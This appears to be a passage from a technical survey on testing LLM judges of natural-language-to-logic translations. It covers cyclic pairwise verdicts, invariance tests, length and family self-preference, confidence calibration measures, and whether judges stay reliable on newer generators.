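Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle if the judge applies a different standard to each pair. It might prefer A to B because A has the right quantifier, B to C because B includes every condition, and C to A because C has clearer names.

Three pairwise verdicts without ties can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A judge that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in 25% of sets of three, which serves as a baseline. For a stricter test, the solver can find three formulas where the first implies the second and the second implies the third, but neither implication holds in reverse. The researcher then asks the judge which formula in each pair makes the stronger claim. Because the right order is known, the test shows which verdicts in a cycle are wrong.

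Showing each pair in both orders does not remove all cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even when it gave the same verdict in both orders for every pair. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, even though the judge became more accurate. A low cycle rate is a poor reason to choose a judge, since even a judge that always preferred the longer formula would never produce a cycle.

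The surest way to prevent cycles is to give each candidate a single score and sort by it, though coarse scores often tie. Rewording the prompt seems to help less. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and got only limited improvements. Allowing the judge to declare ties made cycles and position bias worse in the experiments with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But a tie is the right answer when both formulas are faithful, so it makes sense to test the judge with and without that option before removing it.

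### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

An invariance test changes how a formula looks but keeps its meaning, then checks that the verdict stays the same. A reverse test makes a small edit that changes the meaning, and checks that the verdict changes too. Take the sentence "Every lamp that is not broken works" and the faithful formula

∀x(Lamp(x) ∧ ¬Broken(x) → Works(x)).

| Edit | New formula | Equivalent? |
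|---|---|---|
| Rename the predicates | ∀x(L(x) ∧ ¬B(x) → W(x)) | Yes, with the new definitions |
| Take the contrapositive | ∀x(¬Works(x) → ¬(Lamp(x) ∧ ¬Broken(x))) | Yes |
| Reorder the conjunction | ∀x(¬Broken(x) ∧ Lamp(x) → Works(x)) | Yes |
| Repeat a condition | ∀x(Lamp(x) ∧ Lamp(x) ∧ ¬Broken(x) → Works(x)) | Yes |
| Swap the quantifier | ∃x(Lamp(x) ∧ ¬Broken(x) → Works(x)) | No |
| Drop the negation | ∀x(Lamp(x) ∧ Broken(x) → Works(x)) | No |

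A judge of faithfulness or equivalence should accept the first four new formulas and reject the last two. A judge of closeness to a reference formula may rank the contrapositive below the reordered version, because the contrapositive looks less like the reference, but it should still rank an exact copy of the reference first. This is worth testing because Thakur and colleagues found that many of their judges sometimes failed to mark a trivia answer correctly even when it was identical to the reference answer.

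Both invariance tests and reverse tests are necessary, because a judge that accepts everything passes every invariance test and fails only the reverse tests. The original formula also has to be faithful, so that a judge that rejects both it and its contrapositive is marked wrong even though its verdicts are consistent.

The edits need some care:

- Renaming must replace a predicate everywhere, including in the list of definitions, and give each predicate a different new name. If "Lamp" and "Lit" both became L, the meaning would change.
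- A solver should check every edited formula. Swapping ∀x∀y for ∀y∀x, for example, looks like an error but changes nothing.
- An edit can turn one legitimate reading of an ambiguous sentence into another. Moving the quantifiers in a translation of "Every student read a book" can do this, so reverse tests should use unambiguous sentences.

With 40 faithful formulas and the six edits in the table, a pointwise judge needs 280 calls. If it makes no mistakes on the 40 contrapositives, its true failure rate on similar ones could still be about 7%. If a developer rewrites the prompt after a failure, the next test should use new formulas.

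Mistakes from real translations make good reverse tests. Zhang and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, where the textbook statement is inf A = −sup(−A). Here inf A is the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers A, and −A is the set with every sign reversed. The human-written Lean version omits the minus sign before "sup", so for A = {1, 2} it implies that 1 = −1. People had checked this statement and missed the error, which makes it a more demanding test than an absurd formula.

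When a judge fails an invariance test, a program can rewrite every candidate in one standard form before judging. This removes superficial differences, but standard forms are often long and hard to read, so the judge may make new mistakes. The invariance tests should therefore be run again on the rewritten formulas.

### Length, wording and stronger generators

The repeated condition in the table tests whether length affects acceptance. To test whether it affects comparisons, a researcher can pair faithful and unfaithful formulas so that the faithful one is longer in half of the pairs. If the judge is right on 95% of those pairs but only 80% of the others, it favours longer formulas. To test for a similar bias toward familiar wording, the researcher can give the unfaithful formula descriptive names and the faithful one names such as P1 and P2, defining the names in both.

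The best evidence on wording comes from ordinary mathematics. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models answer problems from three datasets. A judge then saw two models' answers in both orders and decided whether both, one or neither was correct.

The researchers trained simple programs to predict the judges' verdicts without checking any mathematics. A program that used only patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech predicted 69–73% of the verdicts correctly, and one that used word choice predicted 71–76%. These figures suggest that wording influenced the judges, but they don't measure how much, because word choice also reflects an answer's mathematical content. A program could also do well by always predicting "both" if most pairs contained two correct answers.

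The judges also favoured the model that was better overall, even when its answer was wrong. For pairs with exactly one correct answer, Stephan and colleagues correlated each judge's accuracy with the difference in ability between the two models and found a squared correlation above 0.78. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the better model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly.

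Shared mistakes are another possible explanation. If a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the problem may be misleading in a way that also leads the judge to the same error. To help separate the two explanations, a researcher can rewrite the strong model's wrong formula with neutral names and a standard layout, then ask the judge again. If the judge now rejects the formula, the style was probably responsible; otherwise, a shared mistake is more likely.

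This fault matters more for choosing formulas than for ranking generators. The large judges correctly identified the better model in every pair, because their preference for that model pushed the total in the right direction. But when a judge chose between the two answers to each problem, the result was hardly better than using the stronger model alone, with an average gain of 0.9 points for the best judge. Having the judge model solve the problem too, then taking a majority vote of the three answers, did at least as well on average.

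The judges were models from 2024, so current ones may do much better on these problems. The test is still useful for logic. If a calibration set contains formulas from several generators, the results should include the judge's accuracy on just the sentences that only the weaker generator translated correctly. There are usually few of these sentences, so a judge can do very badly on them and still have a high overall score.

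### Leniency and severity

A judge can be too lenient, accepting unfaithful formulas, or too severe, rejecting faithful ones. The invariance and reverse tests give only a first estimate of both error rates without extra human labels, because a generator's own mistakes may be harder to detect than a dropped negation.

Two judges can differ greatly in strictness. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Five models translated 200 university physics problems into Lean, first in one attempt and then with a chance to revise. Both judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on the logic, mathematics and quality of each translation, producing about 6,000 pairs of verdicts.

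The correlation between the two judges' verdicts was only 0.28 to 0.37. For logic in the first attempt, it was 0.33. That figure and the published acceptance rates imply roughly this split for every 1,000 translations:

| | Qwen accepts | Qwen rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 125 | 298 |
| GPT-4.1-mini rejects | 30 | 547 |

The judges agree on about 67% of the translations. Their different acceptance rates, 42% and 16%, partly explain the low correlation. Even if GPT-4.1-mini had accepted everything that Qwen accepted, the correlation would have been at most 0.50.

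For the two strongest generators, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, more than 95% of the disagreements were cases in which GPT-4.1-mini accepted and Qwen rejected. Meadows and colleagues therefore treat the translations that Qwen accepted as a high-confidence group, since GPT-4.1-mini nearly always accepted them too. But GPT-4.1-mini accepted most of these generators' translations anyway. When judging the logic of GPT-OSS-20B's first attempts, GPT-4.1-mini accepted 73% and Qwen accepted 12.5%. With those acceptance rates, 95% of disagreements would go in that direction even if the two judges' verdicts were unrelated. The pattern is evidence that Qwen is stricter, but only weak evidence that the judges detect the same errors. The comparison includes no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

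A regular difference in strictness would not change the order of the generators, but this one was irregular:

| Generator | GPT-4.1-mini accepts | Qwen accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimina-7B | 10.5% | 14.5% |

Both judges rank GPT-5.1 first, but GPT-OSS-20B falls from second under one judge to fourth under the other, and Kimina rises from last to second. Agreement was lowest in this one of the six ranking comparisons, and mostly good in the others. Still, a team choosing between GPT-OSS-20B and Kimina would get opposite advice depending on which judge it used.

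Even a consistently lenient judge can change a ranking if it uses more than two grades. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that constant error rates preserve the order of generators when the only grades are "right" and "wrong" and the judge is better than chance. With three or more grades, the judge's scores alone may not be enough to determine the true order, no matter how many scores are collected.

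For example, suppose a faithful formula deserves a score of 3, an understatement a 2 and any other formula a 1. Half of generator P's formulas are faithful and half deserve a 1, so its true average is 2.0. Of generator Q's formulas, 10% are faithful, 70% are understatements and 20% deserve a 1, so its true average is 1.9. A judge that always gives understatements a 3 but makes no other mistakes will score P at 2.0 and Q at 2.6.

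For yes-or-no verdicts, human labels can correct the total. If the judge accepts a share *a* of faithful formulas and *f* of unfaithful ones, then

true share of faithful formulas = (share accepted − f) / (a − f).

If *a* is 89%, *f* is 20% and the judge accepts 70% of a generator's formulas, the corrected share is 72%. The correction doesn't improve individual verdicts, so it doesn't help choose a formula for a theorem prover. It is also unreliable when *a* − *f*, known as Youden's J, is small, because it multiplies any error in the accepted share by 1/J.

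Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one generator's error rates to correct another's results. The following invented figures show how that can go wrong:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly faithful | 70% | 75% |
| Faithful formulas accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful formulas accepted | 30% | 10% |
| All formulas accepted | 72% | 70% |
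| Corrected with generator 1's error rates | 70% | 67% |

The raw results put the wrong generator ahead by 2 points, and the correction increases its lead to 3. Fiedler found a real case of this problem in answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Labeling some formulas from every generator is safer, but it requires much of the labeling that the shared correction was meant to avoid.

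### Preference for the judge's own output

GPT-4.1-mini rated GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B far more favourably than Qwen did. All three GPT models come from OpenAI, so this could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or its model family. Or the two generators may have been better, and Qwen too weak to detect it.

For a cleaner test, the researcher can use a solver to find pairs of equivalent formulas with the same predicate names, one written by a model from the judge's own family and one by a model from another. If the judge regularly accepts only its own family's version, it is responding to style. A second test compares how often the judge accepts unfaithful formulas from each family, because the most harmful kind of self-preference is overlooking its own family's mistakes.

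Zhang and colleagues tested for family preference on the miniF2F problems. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each scored translations by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Judge | GPT-4.1's score | Qwen2.5-7B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.891 | 0.703 | 0.188 |
| Lean | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.621 | 0.461 | 0.160 |
| Isabelle | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
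| Isabelle | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.773 | 0.623 | 0.150 |

The Qwen judge scored GPT-4.1 above its own family in both languages, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of family preference. But GPT-4.1 was much the better generator, so this result rules out only a very large preference. The size of GPT-4.1's lead is a more sensitive measure, and it is larger with the GPT judge than with the Qwen judge in both languages, by 0.03 and 0.05. A small family preference could explain this, but so could a Qwen judge that is worse at distinguishing good translations from bad ones.

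Results on other kinds of text vary. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from the research group Epoch AI, whose work includes graphic design and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges favoured short stories from their own model family only slightly.

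These findings are compatible because Hong compared models' work with people's, while Zhang and colleagues compared two models of very different ability. Quality is also harder to define for a chart or a research plan than for a formula, so taste can influence the judgment more. The Epoch result is most relevant to logic when a judge compares a model's formula with one written by a person.

In a study of 20 models reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce judges' self-preference and could increase it. The cause is still unclear, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several possibilities, including models' familiarity with their own text and a preference for a certain style, which they both write in and reward. If style is the cause, hiding the generator's name won't help, but using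 the same vocabulary and layout for all outputs might.

The simplest remedy is to bar judges from scoring their own model family, as Vossler and colleagues do. If a generator comes from a judge's family, that judge can no longer score every generator, so the team needs at least two judges from different families. Their scores are not directly comparable if one judge is stricter, but the team can link the two sets of results using generators that both judges scored. A judge may still favour another company's model because their writing styles are similar, so the test with equivalent formulas should include every generator.

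## Overconfident judges and deciding what people should check

Even the best available judge makes mistakes, and people rarely have time to check every verdict. If the judge's confidence shows which verdicts are likely to be wrong, people can check those and accept the rest.

### Measuring confidence calibration

A judge has good confidence calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A program groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

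ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i and N is the total. Suppose that a judge gives these 100 verdicts on whether formulas are faithful:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9 points |

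The ECE is 12 points, or 0.12. The judge is overconfident, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 75%.

Overconfidence matters when people use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to check. If a check takes two minutes and an undetected mistake wastes twenty, a verdict is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. A team that trusted this judge's confidence would check the 40 verdicts with a confidence below 90% and skip the other 60. But 20% of those 60 are wrong, so the team would miss 12 of the judge's 25 mistakes.

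A judge's confidence can have a low ECE and still not help people decide which verdicts to check. If the judge gave every verdict a confidence of 75%, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would be 0, but every verdict would look equally likely to be wrong. The Brier score helps to detect this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The judge in the table scores 0.200, which is worse than the 0.188 it would score with a constant 75%. Confidences of 60%, 70% and 80%, matching its accuracy in each group, would score 0.183.

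Small samples also produce some calibration error by chance. A perfectly calibrated judge that gave the same confidences as the judge in the table would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 verdicts.

### Four ways to get a confidence value

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) prompts the judge to choose the better of two responses and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

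A program can also read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B", and the model's raw scores for these tokens are l_A and l_B, then

P(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)),

and the confidence is the larger of P(A) and P(B). A difference of 3 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 95%. This takes only one call, but some providers do not reveal the probabilities.

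Another method is to run the same prompt several times and count how often the verdicts agree. Tian and colleagues used ten runs, so seven votes for A and three for B gave a confidence of 70% in A. This takes ten times as much compute and measures consistency rather than correctness, so a judge that always misreads "unless" can give the same wrong verdict in all ten runs.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to predict whether a verdict is right. A probe needs access to those activations and a set of verdicts labelled right or wrong to learn from.

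### How overconfident judges are

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses to problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table gives results for six of the judges, with accuracy measured when they also had to state a confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, asked | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
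|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The weaker judges were the most overconfident. GPT-4o was right no more often than chance, but its ECE of 0.39 suggests that its average confidence was close to 90%. Repeated runs made Claude Sonnet 4 look worse because its ten verdicts rarely differed. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was strangely below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the wrong responses were unusually persuasive or the scoring counted something besides the judge's choice, so the errors reported for the weakest judges may be too high.

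An overconfident judge can still give useful confidence values. GPT-4.1 was right on 83% of the pairs for which its confidence was above 90% or below 10%, compared with 63% of pairs overall. These high- and low-confidence pairs made up 38% of the total.

Combining judges also helped. A majority vote was 80% accurate, with an ECE of 0.11. Tian and colleagues then had one model read all the judges' verdicts and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B as that model, accuracy rose to 86% and the ECE fell to 0.06. GPT-4o was only 50% accurate, because it overruled the majority wrongly 112 times and rightly 6 times.

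Landesberg compared asking with token probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot answers, grouping the pairs by the judge's probability that answer A was better:

| Judge's probability | Asked: average | A was better | Token: average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
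| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The mean error was 0.12 for the probabilities the judge gave when asked and 0.27 for token probabilities. Both means count each row equally, however many pairs it contains, so they are not ECEs. Most token probabilities were in the top and bottom rows, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the rows by their number of pairs would probably raise the mean error for token probabilities. Landesberg explains that token probabilities measure the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer, whereas asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty. The GPT models that Tian and colleagues tested follow the same pattern, but DeepSeek-R1 does not, so the best method depends on the judge.

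Probes can do better than either method. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe for each of eight judges on 4,000 labelled verdicts. They then tested the probes on two datasets that they had not used for training, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench:

| Judge and test set | Accuracy | ECE, asked | ECE, ten runs | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
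| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | **0.077** |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | **0.059** |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | **0.041** | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 94% | **0.027** | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were too cautious on RewardBench. The judges were right so often there that their usual high confidence was close to the truth.

Better calibration hardly improved the order in which people would check the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the probe gave a correct verdict from Qwen 32B higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 69% when Radharapu and colleagues asked the judge how confident it was. For Llama 70B, both figures were 58%. A probe also needs far more labels than a typical calibration set contains, and a team may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes.

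Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested a somewhat newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the probability that each of 320 answers was correct. Its Brier score was 0.232, compared with an average of 0.414 for eight small open models. Claude's stated confidence was therefore only slightly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The strongest current models are newer still, and a team that wants to rely on their confidence should check how accurate it is on its own task.

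### Correcting confidence with labels

If a judge is regularly overconfident, labelled examples can show how far to lower its confidence. Temperature scaling makes this correction with a single number, T. It divides the logarithm of the odds by T, so a T above 1 moves every confidence toward 50%. This T is separate from a model's temperature setting.

With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. In the invented table, the three confidences would change from 60%, 80% and 95% to 55%, 67% and 81%, and the ECE would fall from 0.12 to about 0.02. A team would normally choose the T that best fits one set of labels and measure the result on another.

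Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. It can correct more kinds of error but is more likely to fit badly when there are few labels. Neither method changes the order in which people check the verdicts, as long as a higher original confidence always gives a higher corrected one. The correction only helps them decide where to stop.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. Their eight domains included mathematics, summaries and code, but not translation into logic. For eight small judges, they fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from one domain and applied them to another, in 448 combinations. They also tried fitting on just 16 answers from the new domain:

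| Correction | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | New domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | New domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the right domain did slightly better than a larger number from other domains, though the margins of error overlap. Even the best correction only lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, about what a judge would score by always answering 50%. Most of the gain may have come from lowering badly overconfident judges' confidence in every answer.

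Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with better confidence values, and corrections fitted on another domain were more likely to make them worse. Platt scaling from another domain raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount.

The difference in a judge's accuracy between two domains was only weakly related to whether a correction carried over from one to the other. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 for Platt scaling, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 with answers from another generator. A judge can be equally accurate in two domains even if its confidence relates to its accuracy in opposite ways. Suppose it gives half of its verdicts a confidence of 25% and half 75%. If those figures are correct in one domain and reversed in the other, its accuracy is 50% in both, but a correction from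 the first would be useless in the second.

Correcting confidence scores may also require a new threshold for accepting answers. When Afrin and Shihab kept the threshold at 50%, Platt scaling cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of decisions from 0.51 to 0.73.

Labels can correct a judge's scores as well as its confidence. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested this in *Quantiles, Not Points* on judges including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Their preferred method replaces each of a judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. For example, if 60% of a judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, every 4 from the judge becomes a 3. The method reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, but did not bring the judges' rankings closer to people's. Many methods needed few labels, but none worked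 well on a dataset whose marking criteria changed from item to item.

### Sending the doubtful formulas to people first

Brunello and colleagues used a simpler form of confidence in their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, where more than 40% of the entries had a wrong formula. The judge answered "yes", "no" or "?" for each formula and wrote a replacement unless it answered "yes". People would then review the entries with unreadable answers first, followed by "?", "no" and "yes".

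To measure the saving, the researchers simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects every wrong formula on sight. The table gives the share of entries this reviewer has to see before 90% of the dataset is correct:

| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by Gemma 4 31B, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma as judge | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, best prompt | 46% | 37% |

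On FOLIO, that means reviewing about 55 entries instead of 210. Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first saved much less work than using the judge, even though longer ones are more likely to contain mistakes.

The order of review explains only part of the saving, and a judge that only flagged mistakes could not have saved this much work. FOLIO started with 57.5% of its entries correct, so reaching 90% means fixing at least 32.5% of all entries. The simulated reviewer saw only 20%, so the judge's replacements must have fixed at least another 12.5%. On MALLS, the same calculation gives at least 27%.

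Gemma's "yes" verdicts were right more than 97% of the time, but other judges were less reliable. The average over three models and three datasets was 93%, or about 90% without the one dataset where "yes" was always right because it contained no wrong formulas. Even 97% may be too low for some uses. If a proof depends on six formulas that each have a 97% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are correct is about 83%.

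The method saves work only if the judge rarely rejects correct formulas. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 formulas are correct and two judges each flag 180 of the 200 wrong ones:

| Correct formulas rejected | Formulas to review | Wrong ones among them | Accuracy of the "yes" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 204 | 88% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 420 | 43% | 96.6% |

The second judge doubles the work without finding any more mistakes. It can also introduce mistakes, because it replaces each correct formula it rejects and the replacement may be wrong. The accuracy of the "yes" group is nearly the same for both judges, so high accuracy in that group does not show that a judge rarely rejects correct formulas.

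The wording of the prompt can weaken this assumption. The researchers tried one prompt that told the judge to answer "?" whenever it had any doubt, and another that told it to assume a formula was wrong until it had looked for flaws and found none. With Gemma, both prompts did worse than neutral ones, probably because they led it to flag more correct formulas. A checklist of four properties also did worse, although narrow questions had helped when judges scored Lean statements.

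Gemma's 3% rejection rate on FOLIO is only one result, so Brunello and colleagues recommend a calibration set for each new dataset or model. The rate could be much higher for unfamiliar notation or for a stronger generator whose correct formulas look unusual to the judge. The calibration set needs enough correct formulas to give a useful estimate. If a judge rejects 3 out of 100 correct formulas, its true rejection rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

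A real review also differs from the simulation because people make mistakes and nobody knows when the dataset has reached 90%. Reviewers who look only at flagged formulas will miss the errors that the judge accepted, so they should also check a random sample of the "yes" group to estimate how many errors remain.

Confidence is a less complete guide to what people should check when the judge is choosing between candidates. A check is most useful when the judge is likely to be wrong and a much better candidate is available. If all the candidates are equally bad, correcting the judge's choice gains nothing. Landesberg tried checking the prompts on which a judge's scores for chatbot answers were closest, which worked no better than choosing prompts at random. Measures of uncertainty such as disagreement between repeated samples did better, but captured only about 26% of the value of checking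 the ideal prompts.

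## Applying the chosen judge to new generators

Teams usually test a judge on formulas from the generators they already have, then keep using it when a newer generator comes out. The new generator may make different mistakes or fewer of them, and either change can make the judge's verdicts less reliable. The best evidence from logic is in *Beyond Compilation*, where Zhang and colleagues checked two judges against human judgments and then applied one of them to two generators newer than the judge.

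### Testing the judges on older generators

The 227 statements come from university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and have no reference formulas. Zhang and colleagues accept a Lean translation only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro grade it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 is the stricter judge, and adding Gemini changes few verdicts, since Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

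People checked this rule on two generators. One was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read compiler errors. The other was Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic.

| Translations | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the agent's accepted translations | One expert | 67 of 70 faithful |
| All the agent's rejected translations that compiled | Majority of three reviewers | 54 of 67 unfaithful |
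| Random sample from Aristotle | Majority of the same three | Agreed with the rule on 54 of 59 |

The rule rarely accepts an unfaithful translation but rejects some faithful ones. In the Aristotle sample, six of the 13 rejected translations had failed to compile and needed no judge. The judges rejected the other seven, and people confirmed only four of those rejections.

LeanScorer, an earlier method that combines a model's scores for parts of a statement, agreed with the majority on 45 of the same 59 translations. The two-judge rule alone agreed with the majority on 11 translations, and LeanScorer alone on two. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. But LeanScorer used DeepSeek-V3, an older model, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the method.

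The human labels also contain errors. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translation's assumptions but does not contain the identity, which makes the translation false. GPT-5.2 gave the translation a 6 and Gemini gave it a 10, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. The majority of reviewers was right here, but Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations elsewhere.

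### What a rejection meant for older generators

Of the agent's translations, 87.2% compiled, but the rule accepted only 57.7%. People confirmed that errors accounted for 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap, so a rejection was good evidence that the agent had made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for seven other generators, so they used newer models to review the translations the judge had rejected. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, attributed each rejection to a translation error, a mistake by the judge or a defect in the textbook statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked each answer. If only one model found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol read both reviews and decided. Its decision matched its first review in 27 of 28 such cases, so the final labels are almost entirely GPT-6.1 Sol's.

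The review was tested on 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, and the models were not shown the labels. The review found 47 of the 57 errors the majority had identified. It cleared 8 of the 12 translations the majority had judged faithful, and Lean proved that two of the other four were wrong. When two human reviewers agreed on a translation, the review matched them 84–91% of the time, compared with 77–84% for the third human reviewer. This supports using the review as a substitute for another human reviewer, although 12 faithful translations are too few to measure how often it wrongly finds an error.

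On the seven generators without human labels, the review classed 132 of 145 rejections as translation errors. For six of the seven, these errors made up at least 78% of the rejections. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had only three rejections.

### Two generators newer than the judge

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out after GPT-5.2. Each translated the 227 statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. Gemini-2.5-Pro was unavailable for these runs, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. The table shows its verdicts alone for every generator:

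| Generator | Rejected after compiling | Real errors | Share | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 64 | 53 | 83% | People |
| Aristotle | 5 | 4 | 80% | People |
| Herald, a model trained to write Lean | 26 | 23 | 88% | Review |
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 7 | 5 | 71% | Review |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 10% | Review |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 1 | 4% | Review |

Only 4 of the 54 rejections of outputs from the two newest generators were due to translation errors. The review attributed 32 of the others to the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements, and 7 partly to both. In one case, GPT-5.2 mistook the textbook's permutation, written as a product of two swaps, for its inverse.

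The judge, GPT-5.2, was also inconsistent about statements that are false as printed. Opus added the missing condition to three of them, while Astra translated all three literally. The judge rejected Opus's repairs and gave the literal versions a 10, but did the opposite with a fourth statement.

Opus 5.5 helped review its own 29 translations, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, so self-preference could have led either reviewer to overlook errors. In this run, Opus also saw the other generator's translation of the same statement if GPT-5.2 had accepted it, a setup the validation did not test. But the conclusion does not depend on the review being perfect. Counting every translation that either reviewer flagged gives 8 errors among the 54. Even if the review missed half of the real errors, instead of the one in six it missed in the validation, the total would also be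 about 8.

Lean also provides evidence that does not depend on the reviewers' opinions. Opus agents wrote the proofs, but a fixed program inserted the original statements and checked the results, so the agents could not change what they had to prove. Besides the nine pairs of equivalent translations to which GPT-5.2 had given conflicting verdicts, the Lean proofs refuted the judge's stated reason for four rejections and showed that four rejected translations were equivalent to ones that people had accepted.

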